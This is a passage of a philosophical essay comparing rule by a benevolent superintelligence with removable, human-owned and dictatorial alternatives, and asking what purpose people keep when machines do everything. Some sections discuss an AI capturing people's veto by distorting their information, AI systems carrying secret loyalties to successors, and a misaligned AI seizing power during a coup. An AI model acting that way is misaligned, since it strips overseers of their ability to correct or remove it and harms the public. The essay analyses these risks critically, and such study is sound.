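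Another difference is that Swinburne's God is good by nature, whereas a superintelligence could have any aims, so trusting a real AI would be far riskier than trusting God. The full-satisfaction scenario removes much of this difference by assuming that the AI never fails. Luck's comparison therefore fits that scenario better than it fits any AI we are likely to build.

The story about the aliens fits the scenario less well. If the decadent humans most deeply want the aliens gone, the AI will help with the attack. The ruler Luck defends would disappoint people for the sake of others, so it differs from the AI unless people's deepest wants happen to be better than their plans.

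His story is still a problem for the removable case, because humans who were determined to attack could remove the AI first. A removable AI could refuse to build the weapons, and the rules could require a long delay between a vote to remove it and its removal. These measures would make an attack less likely but wouldn't prevent it. Anyone who prefers the removable case has to accept some risk that people will use their power to do terrible things.

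Parents are a poor model for the base case. Their power shrinks as their children grow up, and courts can take children away from abusive parents, whereas the AI's power in the base case never ends and no court has authority over it.

### Challenging a ruler that nobody can understand

Sparrow assumes that people could not overthrow a superintelligence by force. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds instead that people might not be able to judge what it was doing. Rost considers a superintelligence that has a limited role in government and tries to do its job faithfully. A constitution confines it to certain tasks, human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. This arrangement is much closer to the removable case than to the base case.

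Rost applies six tests to the arrangement: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limited scope and resilience. The arrangement fails structurally on four of them. Better institutions might fix the problems of scope and resilience. Rost thinks the problems of legitimacy and non-domination require new theory, because existing accounts assume that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds.

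Central bankers understand monetary policy better than most politicians, but politicians can still check them. The bank publishes its reasoning, its officials testify before the legislature, and politicians choose their successors. If the published reasoning is obscure, the legislature can still see whether inflation is on target and demand an explanation. With a superintelligence, these checks would all fail if people couldn't evaluate its performance.

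Being able to inspect the AI's reasoning might not be enough. Rost distinguishes opacity, where we lack the tools to see how a system reached a decision, from incomprehensibility, where we can see every step but no human can follow them. Engineers may be able to solve the first problem, but that would not solve the second.

People can sometimes judge results without understanding how someone achieved them, as a diner can judge a meal without knowing how to cook. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People could assess whether it does so from its record. Rost replies that a superintelligence could shape the measures people use to assess it. This objection is stronger for some matters than for others. A villager can tell that the AI has cured her back pain, but she is much less able to tell whether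 it has influenced what she wants, or whether another way of running the village would have suited her better.

Hamilton describes a more hopeful argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think government by algorithm could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and isn't swayed by hunger or pride. But they add that citizens must have equal influence over it. The argument therefore supports, at most, the case of a removable AI, and it suits simple algorithms better than a superintelligence that pursues aims.

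Rost's analysis also raises a difficulty about what "removable" means. A superintelligence that accepts correction is accepting limits it could presumably overcome. Rost considers several explanations for this: it might value accepting the limits, be designed so that it can't escape them, or not be capable enough to escape them. It might also conclude for itself that keeping people's trust is the best way to govern.

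If people could remove the AI only with its consent, their power over it would depend on its goodwill, and by Pettit's conditions it would still dominate them. The removable case gives people republican freedom only if they could remove the AI against its will, perhaps because they controlled hardware it couldn't replace. The case assumes that they can, but nobody has shown how to ensure this with a system far more intelligent than its overseers.

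Pettit also wants people in every part of society to be able to challenge particular decisions, and removing the AI is a crude way to do that. If the AI wronged one village and everyone else was happy, the villagers could hardly persuade the rest of humanity to switch it off. People in the removable case can correct the AI as well as remove it, but a small minority would need something like a court that could order a correction on its behalf.

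### Verdicts on the Culture

Readers of Banks's novels have argued about the same issue. In *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum* (June 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the Culture "a disastrous scenario", though he thought many others far worse. Banks was much fonder of it. When Strange Horizons asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, he answered "Probably too much" and added, "La Culture: c'est moi."

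Several of Mowshowitz's readers were surprised by his verdict. One argued that freedom is valuable because it lets people choose what is good for them, so they should defer to something that knows better than they do what they want. Another compared the Minds to an airline pilot, who could fly her passengers into a mountain or cut off their oxygen. The passengers still don't want to take the controls, because she flies better than they would.

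A critic answered that pilots remain accountable. If a pilot harms her passengers, investigators will look into it, a court may imprison her, and the victims' families can sue. Even in a lawless society, she would have to sleep, and other people would outnumber her. None of this is true of a Mind. In *Excession*, a group of Minds tries to trick a cruel species into a war that will give the Culture an excuse to conquer it. Another Mind reads people's thoughts without permission, a serious taboo, and its main punishment is an insulting nickname.

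The defender of the pilot analogy objected that these examples contradict the premise that the Minds are benevolent. The critic replied that people could never regain control, even if the Minds later stopped being benevolent. That is a good reason to keep control of any AI we might actually build, but it doesn't apply to an AI that is certain to stay benevolent.

Another weakness of the pilot analogy is that passengers choose where to go, and the pilot decides only how to get them there. The AI in the base case works out the destination itself, and people can't opt out, though a defender could say that it also takes them where they most deeply want to go.

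A 2025 online essay, *the culture novels as a dystopia*, suggests that the Minds interfere more than they admit. Any citizen could use the Culture's technology to raise an army of clones who share their beliefs, but nobody has overrun the Culture this way, so the essay infers that the Minds must prevent it, openly or secretly. If so, the citizens are less free than they appear, even on the non-interference view, although most people would probably welcome a rule against clone armies. Pettit would ask whether the citizens could challenge that rule.

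### Whether freedom is more than insurance

Much of the case for freedom is that it protects people if a kind ruler turns cruel. Suppose a ruler has a 2 per cent chance of turning cruel each year. Over fifty years, the chance that he does so at least once is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent. A ruler that lasts much longer needs a much lower yearly risk to be as safe overall. An AI with only a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each year would still have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a million years. People would have some protection if they could remove it.

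That protection carries a risk, because people might also remove a good AI by mistake. Let p be the chance that the AI turns bad and q the chance that people wrongly remove a good one. Suppose that either disaster would do the same amount of harm, L, and that people always remove a bad AI in time. The power to remove it is then worth (p − q)L as insurance. In the base case the AI never turns bad, so p is 0 and adding that power would be worth −qL as insurance, which is zero at best.

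Someone who values freedom only because it protects people if something goes wrong should therefore be indifferent between the base case and the removable case, or slightly prefer the base case. Critics of the base case need to show that freedom is worth having even when nothing can go wrong.

One could argue that freedom is part of a good life. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) shows how much depends here on the theory of well-being. An AI that sincerely wants people to do well has no reason to kill them, but it may have a reason to make them less likely to overrule it. It could earn their trust, in which case they would see accurately what it was doing, keep the power to overrule it, and choose not to. Or it could capture their veto by distorting their information or making it harder for them to organise, so that they kept the power only formally.

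In both cases nobody overrules the AI, and life might feel the same. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with capture as long as it felt fine. But Martha Nussbaum's list of what people should be able to do and be includes control over one's environment. On her view, capture harms everyone who lives under the AI, even if the AI serves them perfectly in other ways.

Clark leaves open whether a human veto is valuable beyond protecting welfare, but considers Harry Frankfurt's puzzle about unused powers. In the puzzle, a man decides to do something, unaware that someone else is ready to make him do it if he wavers. He doesn't waver, so the other person never intervenes, and most people would say he is fully responsible for what he does. If the other person's unused power takes nothing away from him, people may seem to lose nothing when their veto goes unused.

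Clark answers that it matters why the power goes unused. In Frankfurt's story, the other person stays idle because the man acts for his own reasons. A human veto is intact if people leave it unused for their own reasons, but not if the AI has arranged for them never to use it. This explains what is wrong with capture, but it helps less against the base case, in which people never had a veto to capture. A defender of the base case could even use Frankfurt's story to argue that the villagers are fully responsible for votes that the AI never overrules. They probably are, but being responsible doesn't make them free in Pettit's sense, since a slave is also responsible for how he spends an afternoon when his master leaves him alone.

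A more direct argument is that needing permission is demeaning, even if you always get it. Until 1965, a married woman in France needed her husband's permission to open a bank account. If her husband signed whatever she put in front of him, she ran little risk, but she could still reasonably resent having to ask. In the nineteenth century, Alexis de Tocqueville made a similar complaint about a whole society. Clark quotes his description of a mild and provident power that keeps people "in perpetual childhood".

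The French example may be persuasive partly because the husband was no better qualified than his wife to manage her money, so the law was insulting in treating her as his inferior. A superintelligence would be better than people at most things and would treat them all alike, so nobody would have to ask another person for a favour. Its rule would therefore be less insulting, but perhaps still insulting to some degree, because knowing what is best for people is different from having a right to run their lives.

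There is also good reason to give less weight to our intuitions about kind masters. Every unaccountable ruler we know of has been dangerous, so people who try to imagine a perfectly safe master may really be imagining one that only looks safe. But freedom doesn't need to be worth very much in itself to justify preferring a ruler people can remove. Such a ruler offers the same service, so freedom only needs to be worth more than the risk that people will misuse their power.

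### Whether consent would make a difference

Suppose all 1,001 villagers, well informed and under no pressure, vote to make the AI their ruler. If they can reverse the decision next year, they have delegated their power, as people do when they appoint a trustee or a central banker. If they can never reverse it, they have put themselves in the base case.

Mill discussed a similar choice in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that the law should generally let people make their own decisions, but that it should not enforce an agreement in which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill argued that we leave people's choices alone because we value their liberty. A person who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose, so Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that he be free to do it.

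His argument applies only partly to the villagers. A slave gives up nearly every choice, whereas people in the base case give up the choice of who has the final say but still decide where to live, whom to marry and what to do all day. We also respect other irreversible choices, such as having a child or donating a kidney. But a kidney donor who regrets her decision can still make new decisions that nobody has the power to overrule. The villagers can't, so their vote is closer to Mill's case than their everyday freedoms suggest.

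People's reasons for consenting matter too. Sparrow accepts that people might sometimes be right to agree to become an AI's pets, but he describes this as "threat rather than promise". If the alternative were extinction, nearly everyone would agree to the AI's rule. Their agreement would justify whatever the AI had to do to save them, but it would be a much weaker justification for ruling them ten thousand years after the danger had passed.

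In an emergency, ancient Rome could appoint a dictator for up to six months. In a traditional story that Rost retells, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost observes that the arrangement worked because a dictator lived among people who expected him to give up power and could make him suffer if he didn't. A superintelligence might have no such reason to resign.

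Even if people can withdraw their consent at first, they may gradually lose the ability to do so. Rost describes a legislature that sees how well an AI has handled one area of policy and gives it another. Suppose there are twenty areas and the legislature hands over one a year. Every transfer is democratic and may be sensible by itself, but after twenty years the legislature has nothing left to do. A crisis can speed this up, because people are likely to approve of an AI that exceeds its powers and saves them. Regular votes on whether to renew the AI's authority would help only if people could still manage without it, and they would have little choice if voting no meant that the hospitals closed.

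Later generations are a further difficulty. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in 1762 that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. A girl born in the village a year after the vote never agreed to the AI's rule, and in time most people living under it may be in her position.

In the base case, the first generation's decision binds everyone after it. A defender of the base case can point out that everyone is born under laws they didn't choose, but when the girl grows up in an ordinary democracy, or in the removable case, she can join others in changing those laws. The AI in the base case could hold a new vote in every generation, but the vote would just be more advice unless people could enforce the result, and then they would be in the removable case.

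The defender might say instead that the girl would consent if she understood how well the AI ruled. Perhaps she would, but that doesn't clearly give the AI authority over her. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that whoever knows best has a right to be in charge. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation if she understood it still has to ask her.

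In the removable case, each generation can consent by leaving the AI in place, provided that people know what it is doing and could really remove it. Consent then doesn't depend on one vote or on guesses about what later generations would have agreed to. A lack of objections is much weaker evidence of consent in the base case, where people may stay quiet because they are content or because objecting would change nothing.

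## Purpose and achievement when nothing needs doing

Even if the villagers could vote the AI out every year, there might be nothing anyone needed them to do. The AI would grow their food, cure their illnesses and teach their children better than they could. Some people object that lives in a full-satisfaction scenario would be pleasant but pointless. The objection applies to the removable case almost as much as to the base case, so more freedom doesn't answer it.

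### Losing jobs and losing the need for effort

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom separates the problem of shallow redundancy, where nobody needs people's paid work, from that of deep redundancy, where nobody needs their effort for any purpose, including their own. People today may run partly to stay fit and study Spanish partly to speak it. Under deep redundancy, tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit the language into their brains. According to Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, Bostrom finds that many activities we think we value for themselves lose their appeal once they stop being useful.

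A few jobs might outlast the rest because customers want a human to do them. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians. Some customers may only care that the worker is conscious, and Chace notes that conscious machines could then take those jobs too.

Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. He would solve it with a culture that teaches people to use their leisure well, through nature, games, conversation and the arts. A *Book Review* on the site GreaterWrong reports his argument that children and retired people already live without jobs, and that we don't regard them as failures.

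### What happens to people who don't need to work

Lottery winners are the usual evidence that getting what you want doesn't make you much happier. In 1978 the psychologists Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners in Illinois with 22 people from the same areas. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the others rated theirs at 3.82. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a study this small could easily have missed a real benefit. The winners also took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking to a friend.

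In 2020, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini used much better data, from a survey of more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared people who had won different amounts by chance. Those who had won more were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not faded after a decade. The effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller.

But few of these winners had stopped working. In a related Swedish study from 2017, winners' earnings fell by only about 1.1 per cent of the prize per year, or $1,100 a year for someone who won $100,000. The lottery findings are therefore better evidence about the effects of having money than about the effects of having nothing to do.

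Retirement is a closer comparison. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans studied 8,113 American adults in 2021 and found that retiring increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. This counts against the view that work gives most lives their purpose, though people who love their jobs may fare differently.

Unemployment can look much worse. When the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929, almost everyone there lost their job. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that the villagers, who now had all day to read, borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, even though the library had stopped charging. But the villagers were also poor and had not chosen to stop working. People in the full-satisfaction scenario would have plenty of money, and nobody would look down on them for being out of work.

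I think this evidence makes shallow redundancy look quite manageable, but we can't learn much from it about deep redundancy, because a retired woman may still look after her grandchildren, run a choir and nurse a sick husband, and all of them need her.

### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against the deeper problem. The first is pleasure, which technology could make far more intense and varied. The second is the richness of experience, since people with better minds could appreciate beauty or physics in ways we can't. The third is activities that people do for their own sake, such as drinking tea or walking a dog.

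The fourth defence is artificial purpose, in which people adopt a goal to have something to strive for. Nobody needs to climb Everest, but a person who decides to climb it has reasons to train and plan. The last defence is what Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement, where other people or a tradition give someone a task that a machine can't take over. A man's carved gift to his wife expresses something that a better carving by the AI would not. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* adds the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, and only they can do that.

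The last two defences can combine in suspicious ways. In one scheme Alexander discusses, Ann promises to be sad unless Bob climbs Everest, so his climb now makes a real difference to her. Alexander finds this gimmicky, and it is hard to disagree, since Ann has made a problem so that Bob can solve it. The grandmother wanted her family to remember her, but not in order to give them something to do, which is why her wish seems a better source of purpose.

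In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) accepts that such lives could be rich, but objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure or beauty against a loss of meaning. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether the trade is worth making. The review on GreaterWrong criticizes Bostrom for being too attached to the values of people who currently argue about utopia, and notes that some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose. Someone who lived for a million years might also stop caring about purpose, but if she stopped because nothing she did ever mattered, she might only have adapted to her situation.

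### What achievement and meaning require

In *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016) summarises a theory of achievement that she developed in a book. On her theory, an achievement is a difficult process through which a person competently brings about a result. Tying your shoes is normally too easy to be an achievement, but it is one for a man with one arm. Winning the lottery is not an achievement because the winner's competence has nothing to do with it.

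An achievement can be valuable even if its result is worthless. Crossing a finish line does nobody any good, but a record marathon is still a great achievement. Bradford explains this by arguing that using our characteristic human capacities is good for us. These include reason, which we exercise when we act competently, and the will, which we exercise when we do something difficult.

On this account, achievement could survive deep redundancy, because a task can be hard for a person even if a machine would find it easy. Bradford considers the objection that this would give us reason to wash our clothes on a washboard. She answers that we usually have more valuable achievements to pursue, such as a career or a family. That answer is weaker in a world where people have endless time and no careers. But Bradford observes that people already bake bread and brew beer when they could buy better,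 and nobody thinks they are wasting their lives.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that a person loves things worthy of love and engages with them in a positive way. John Rawls's example of a person who loves counting blades of grass doesn't meet this standard, because counting grass isn't worthy of love. Nor does a bored doctor, who does worthwhile work but doesn't love it. A cellist who loves playing Bach with her friends does meet it, even if an AI could play better.

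Thaddeus Metz has a stricter theory. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that people in a deep utopia would lack something crucial by Metz's standard, because they could not orient themselves towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that isn't enough.

Appreciation does seem to have some value. But most of us would find a life spent curing malaria more meaningful than one spent admiring the AI that cured it, so Bostrom's reply probably reduces the loss without removing it. I also suspect that people could still produce more value than he concedes. When a man comforts his sister, for example, it helps her partly because he is her brother.

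These theories also give different results in the deceived case. A minister there may work hard on a housing law and feel her life is full of purpose. If the AI would have produced the same houses whatever she did, she hasn't competently brought anything about, so by Bradford's definition the houses are not her achievement, and she has achieved less than her counterpart in the base case, who paints watercolours.

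### A mountain with a helicopter nearby

Mountaineering is the easy case because standing on a summit was never useful. A machine that can put people there at once therefore takes nothing away from the climb. Bradford points out that reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter is hardly an achievement, and climbers don't feel that the helicopter makes their efforts pointless.

The AI may take the danger out of climbing. If it will catch anyone who falls, some climbers will feel that they are only pretending. Alexander likes a suggestion Bostrom makes in passing, that there could be zones where the technology doesn't work and people who die really die. He then asks what should happen to a climber who lies in a crevasse shouting that she has changed her mind. The AI would have to choose between what she wanted that morning and what she wants now.

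Eliezer Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* summarises a series of essays from 2009 on what would make a utopia worth living in. He thinks that offering people a way round a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they never use it. That may be true of some people, but others still climb mountains in the Alps that tourists go up by cable car every day.

### A child with a better nanny

Bradford counts raising a child as an achievement because it is difficult. But a climber who insists on doing things the hard way risks mainly herself, while the result of parenting matters enormously to the child. If an AI nanny would be kinder, more patient and better at teaching, a father who insists on doing everything himself may be giving his daughter a worse upbringing to preserve his sense of purpose.

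In the interview with Bi, Bostrom calls relationships one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. He thinks that even if a robot replaced a parent and nobody noticed the difference, something of value might be lost, because the relationship between parent and child would have ended. This seems right, and it suggests dividing the work. The AI can change nappies and help with algebra, since a child doesn't need her father in particular for those. But she may want him at her school play, where nobody else can take his place.

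What remains is real but fairly small. Chace adds that parenting would fill too little of a very long life to give the whole of it a purpose. A woman who lives for a thousand years and spends twenty of them bringing up a child spends 2 per cent of her life on it. She will still be a mother afterwards, and she will have friends, but she will need something else to give most of her days a purpose.

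### A theorem that a machine has already proved

Mathematicians already face this situation. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect to ever again prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it".

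In October OpenAI released 372 more results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the best solution to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Aaronson reports that their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked". *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, cried that night and woke his daughter.

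By Bradford's standard, proving a theorem that a machine has already proved is still an achievement if you don't look at the answer, because it is as hard as it ever was. But many mathematicians mourn the loss of their place in a shared human story. Steven Strogatz told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels as if Archimedes were writing to him. In a message quoted in Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Josephine Yu says that when she does research, she feels part of a story that people have been developing for thousands of years. She expects machines talking to machines to dominate it from now on.

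Solving a private puzzle can't replace useful work, because part of the point of that work was to give other people something they lacked. Even before AI, people could lose their reason to work on a problem because someone else had got there first. David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls announcing a result in some slides and never writing out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would finish it, then realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's incentive to do so.

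Others are more hopeful. Baker thinks the main point of mathematics is human understanding, and that people will keep doing it for the same reason they still play chess. *Math after AI* (2026) also observes that chess is thriving decades after computers overtook the best players. In UnHerd, Archer compares mathematicians to a piano student who practises Bach even though perfect recordings exist. Archer was replying to Hampshire, who describes a "profound spiritual crisis" in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* and regards the usual consolations as self-soothing.

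The comparison with music helps less than it seems to, because a mathematician often hopes to discover something nobody knows, while a pianist never expected to be the first to hear the piece.

For now, people are also still needed to understand what the machines have found. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, fills 17 million lines of code that no human has read. A readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Peter Scholze makes a similar complaint in a remark quoted in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). He says that when people found a record-breaking elliptic curve, a kind of equation that number theorists study, they also explained it geometrically, but the newer records came with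 only equations.

This work would not survive deep redundancy, because a superintelligence could explain its own proofs better than any human. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) suggests a role that might last longer. He wants mathematicians to decide what they want for their subject instead of trying to predict its future. They could still decide which mathematics is interesting and worth discussing. An AI might predict their choices, but those choices would still set the subject's direction.

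The grief of 2026 may be a poor preview of the full-satisfaction scenario. Baker's colleagues are also angry at the conduct of AI companies and afraid for their students' careers, and neither problem would exist in that scenario. More importantly, OpenAI did not ask Moshkovitz what she most deeply wanted. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that people mocked this complaint, but the AI in the scenario would have to take it seriously.

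The AI could keep the proof to itself. Bostrom suggests in the interview that ignorance might become scarce, and that people could save some mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne. This would work best for results without practical uses, since a patient who needs a cure shouldn't have to wait for a scientist to enjoy finding it. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson wonders whether he would want a solution to P versus NP, the central problem of his field, if getting it destroyed mathematics as a human activity. Keeping quiet would give mathematicians back the chance to be the first humans to know, but they still wouldn't be needed, because the AI could tell them the answer whenever they asked.

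### Games as the ideal of existence

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought about this situation in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. More exactly, it has four parts:

- a goal that one could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole
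- rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand
- the less efficient means that the rules allow, such as hitting it with a club
- the player's acceptance of the rules because they make the game possible.

Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines supply everything people want, including knowledge and love. Work has no purpose there, so the only activity left is playing games, in which people value the obstacles themselves. He concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence, because it is what we would do if we didn't need to do anything else.

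One of his characters, Seeker, wants to discover scientific truths that the computers already hold. He can still do so if he agrees not to look them up, which makes his science a game, like a crossword solved without turning to the answers. The Grasshopper also has a darker vision, in which people can't bear to learn that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that old scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines. Some mathematicians now promise never to use AI, which resembles this part of the story.

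John Danaher defends a similar ideal in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks we should accept that machines will take over the world's practical work, and move into what he calls a virtual utopia, where people pursue goals whose stakes they know to be trivial. A chess club is virtual in his sense, even though nobody wears a headset. The players are real, and so are their improvement, friendships and acts of courage. Because they know they are playing, they are not deceived, which separates Danaher's proposal from the experience machine.

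Alexander doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If scientists could read a girl's genes and calculate exactly how much she would lift after two years of the best possible programme, spectators would learn only who had missed a session. Sports that involve chance would suffer less, because a team with a 78.6 per cent chance of winning would still lose about one match in five. The AI could also withhold its predictions, as it could its proofs.

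A more serious objection is that games are a poor substitute for things that matter outside them. Suppose two women make equally difficult journeys across a mountain range, one for sport and the other to bring medicine to a village. On Bradford's account, both have achieved something, but the second has also saved lives. If every achievement were like the first woman's, the best kind of achievement would be gone. Yudkowsky adds that playing one great video game after another "does not make a life story", because nothing that happens in one has lasting consequences. A commenter on his summary replies that people can carry skills and friendships from one game to the next. They can, but then much of the value comes from the friendships rather than the games.

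So Suits was probably wrong that only games would be left. But losing the second kind of achievement also has a good side, which his critics tend to overlook. The woman with the medicine, like the nurse who wants her patients to need her, is useful only while people are ill.

### An AI that sets the rules and stays out of the way

Yudkowsky's answer is more about how the AI helps than about what people do all day. In *Free to Optimize*, he says help can go wrong by cutting the link between a person's choices and what happens to her, or by seeming so reliable that she no longer feels any pressure to use her own strength.

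Suppose an AI's goal is for a businesswoman to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250 and leaves. It would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing, though the $250 looks like almost no help. A second AI gives her $1,000,000 and lets her keep whatever she earns on top.

| | Total if she works hard | Total if she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
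|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| The AI makes sure she has $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The second AI gives her 4,000 times as much money but interferes less with her life, because every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer. An AI can therefore be extremely generous without making people's efforts pointless, provided it doesn't adjust its help to cancel out what they do.

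Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should improve the rules of the world and then leave people to live their own lives within them. People don't pray for exceptions to gravity, because they understand that it has none, and engineers build aeroplanes instead. Better rules might make mistakes less cruel. A child who touched a hot stove would still get a blister, but a driver who looked away for two seconds wouldn't spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. A commenter objects that such rules might be so complicated that only a mind could apply them, and people would then be living with a meddling god after all. The objection seems right about the driver, because physical laws can't easily distinguish a careless crash from a deliberate one.

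Stable rules can also conflict with giving people what they most deeply want. A man whose business is failing may want to be rescued more than he wants a world without rescues, while someone who wants to manage on her own would prefer the stable rules. The AI might therefore need to offer places with different rules and let people move between them.

Somebody would have to decide which places to allow, and whether a fallen climber who begs for help should get it. Alexander remarks that such open questions could make politics a source of meaning even in utopia. But people would settle them only in the removable case. There they would also have to decide whether to keep the AI, and the AI can't take over that decision without ending the arrangement. Overseeing an AI that never fails wouldn't make someone feel useful every day, because there would be nothing to correct and each person would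 have only a tiny share of the job.

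## Rule by an AI compared with rule by a few people

An AI under human control may be controlled by only a few people. In the removable case people share control, but in the owned case it belongs to a small group who happen to be kind. Someone who dislikes the base case because no human has the final say still has to decide whether it would be better for a few people to have it.

### Why rulers have needed other people

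In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, but workers across the country went on strike, many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow included the heads of the army, the police and the secret service, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

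AI could remove the check that people have on rulers when they can refuse to cooperate. If machines did the work of soldiers, clerks and power-station engineers, and obeyed whoever commanded them, rulers would no longer have to worry about strikes or about soldiers refusing to fire. Gradual disempowerment would weaken this check without anyone planning it. In a coup, a few people would deliberately exploit that weakness, leading to power concentration, in which a small group gains control over everyone else.

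In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup more likely. One is that AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of to the law. A human officer can refuse an illegal order from a president, but a military AI built to obey the president would carry it out.

The loyalty could also be secret. A government might rely on AI systems that seemed to serve the public but served someone at the company that made them. If those systems helped to design later ones, they could pass the loyalty on without anyone noticing. A few people could also have sole access to the most capable systems. They would in effect have an enormous staff of brilliant advisers, while the legislators and judges meant to check them had much weaker help.

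Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions, and setting rules against AI systems helping with coups. These measures are easier to introduce while most soldiers and officials are still human, because people can still enforce them.

A dictator who took power this way might not keep it. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the job and can't easily use other people to supervise it. The reader adds that if the AI did hand over the country as instructed, that would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

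### Three kinds of rule

An ordinary AI-backed dictatorship differs from the owned case only in what the rulers want. In both, one person or a few people give orders to an obedient AI that defeats all opposition.

| | Base case | Owned case | AI-backed dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose desires the AI serves | Everyone's | The owners', who want everyone well served | The dictator's |
| Who can correct a mistake | Only the AI | The owners | The dictator |
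| What happens at succession | Nothing, because the AI doesn't die | New owners may want something else | An heir or a rival takes over, or the AI goes on following a dead man's orders |
| How likely the ruler is to stay kind | Certain, because the scenario assumes it | It depends entirely on the owners' goodwill | He may never have been kind |
| Whether it can be undone | Only if the AI steps back | Only if the owners give up their power | Only if the dictator gives up his power or loses control of the AI |

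For everyone except the dictator and his friends, the base case is far better than the dictatorship. Critics of rule by AI often compare it with a well-run democracy, which might not be available. If people had to choose between a perfectly benevolent AI and a selfish man with an army of machines, very few would choose the man just because he was human.

The owned case is harder to compare with the base case. Suppose the owners order their AI to give everyone what they most deeply want. Life is then the same as in the base case until the owners change the order. They might do so over something petty, such as a popular song that mocks them, and nobody else could stop them.

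The owners' power to correct the AI is an advantage if the AI makes mistakes, such as misunderstanding what a remote community wants. But the owners could also override it when it was right, for example by ordering it to stop protecting the songwriter. In the full-satisfaction scenario the AI never fails anyone, so the owners can use their power only to keep things as they are or make them worse.

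Succession makes an AI owned by a few people look even worse. Marcus Aurelius, who ruled Rome until the year 180, was reputed to be one of its wisest emperors. His son Commodus was so cruel and erratic that members of his own court conspired to kill him. Suppose each new group of owners has a 90 per cent chance of being kind and rules for thirty years. The chance that ten successive groups are all kind is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, so most such arrangements would go wrong within three centuries.

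Owners could avoid this by using the AI to stay alive, or by ordering it to follow their wishes after their deaths. Nobody could then correct a mistake in those wishes, so the owned case would become much like the base case, with the dead owners' aims in place of the AI's.

A dictator with worse aims than giving everyone what they most deeply want could use an AI to keep enforcing his orders after he died. Until now, death has been one of the more reliable limits on dictatorship. Spain held free elections within two years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975, but it might not have if an AI had still been enforcing his orders.

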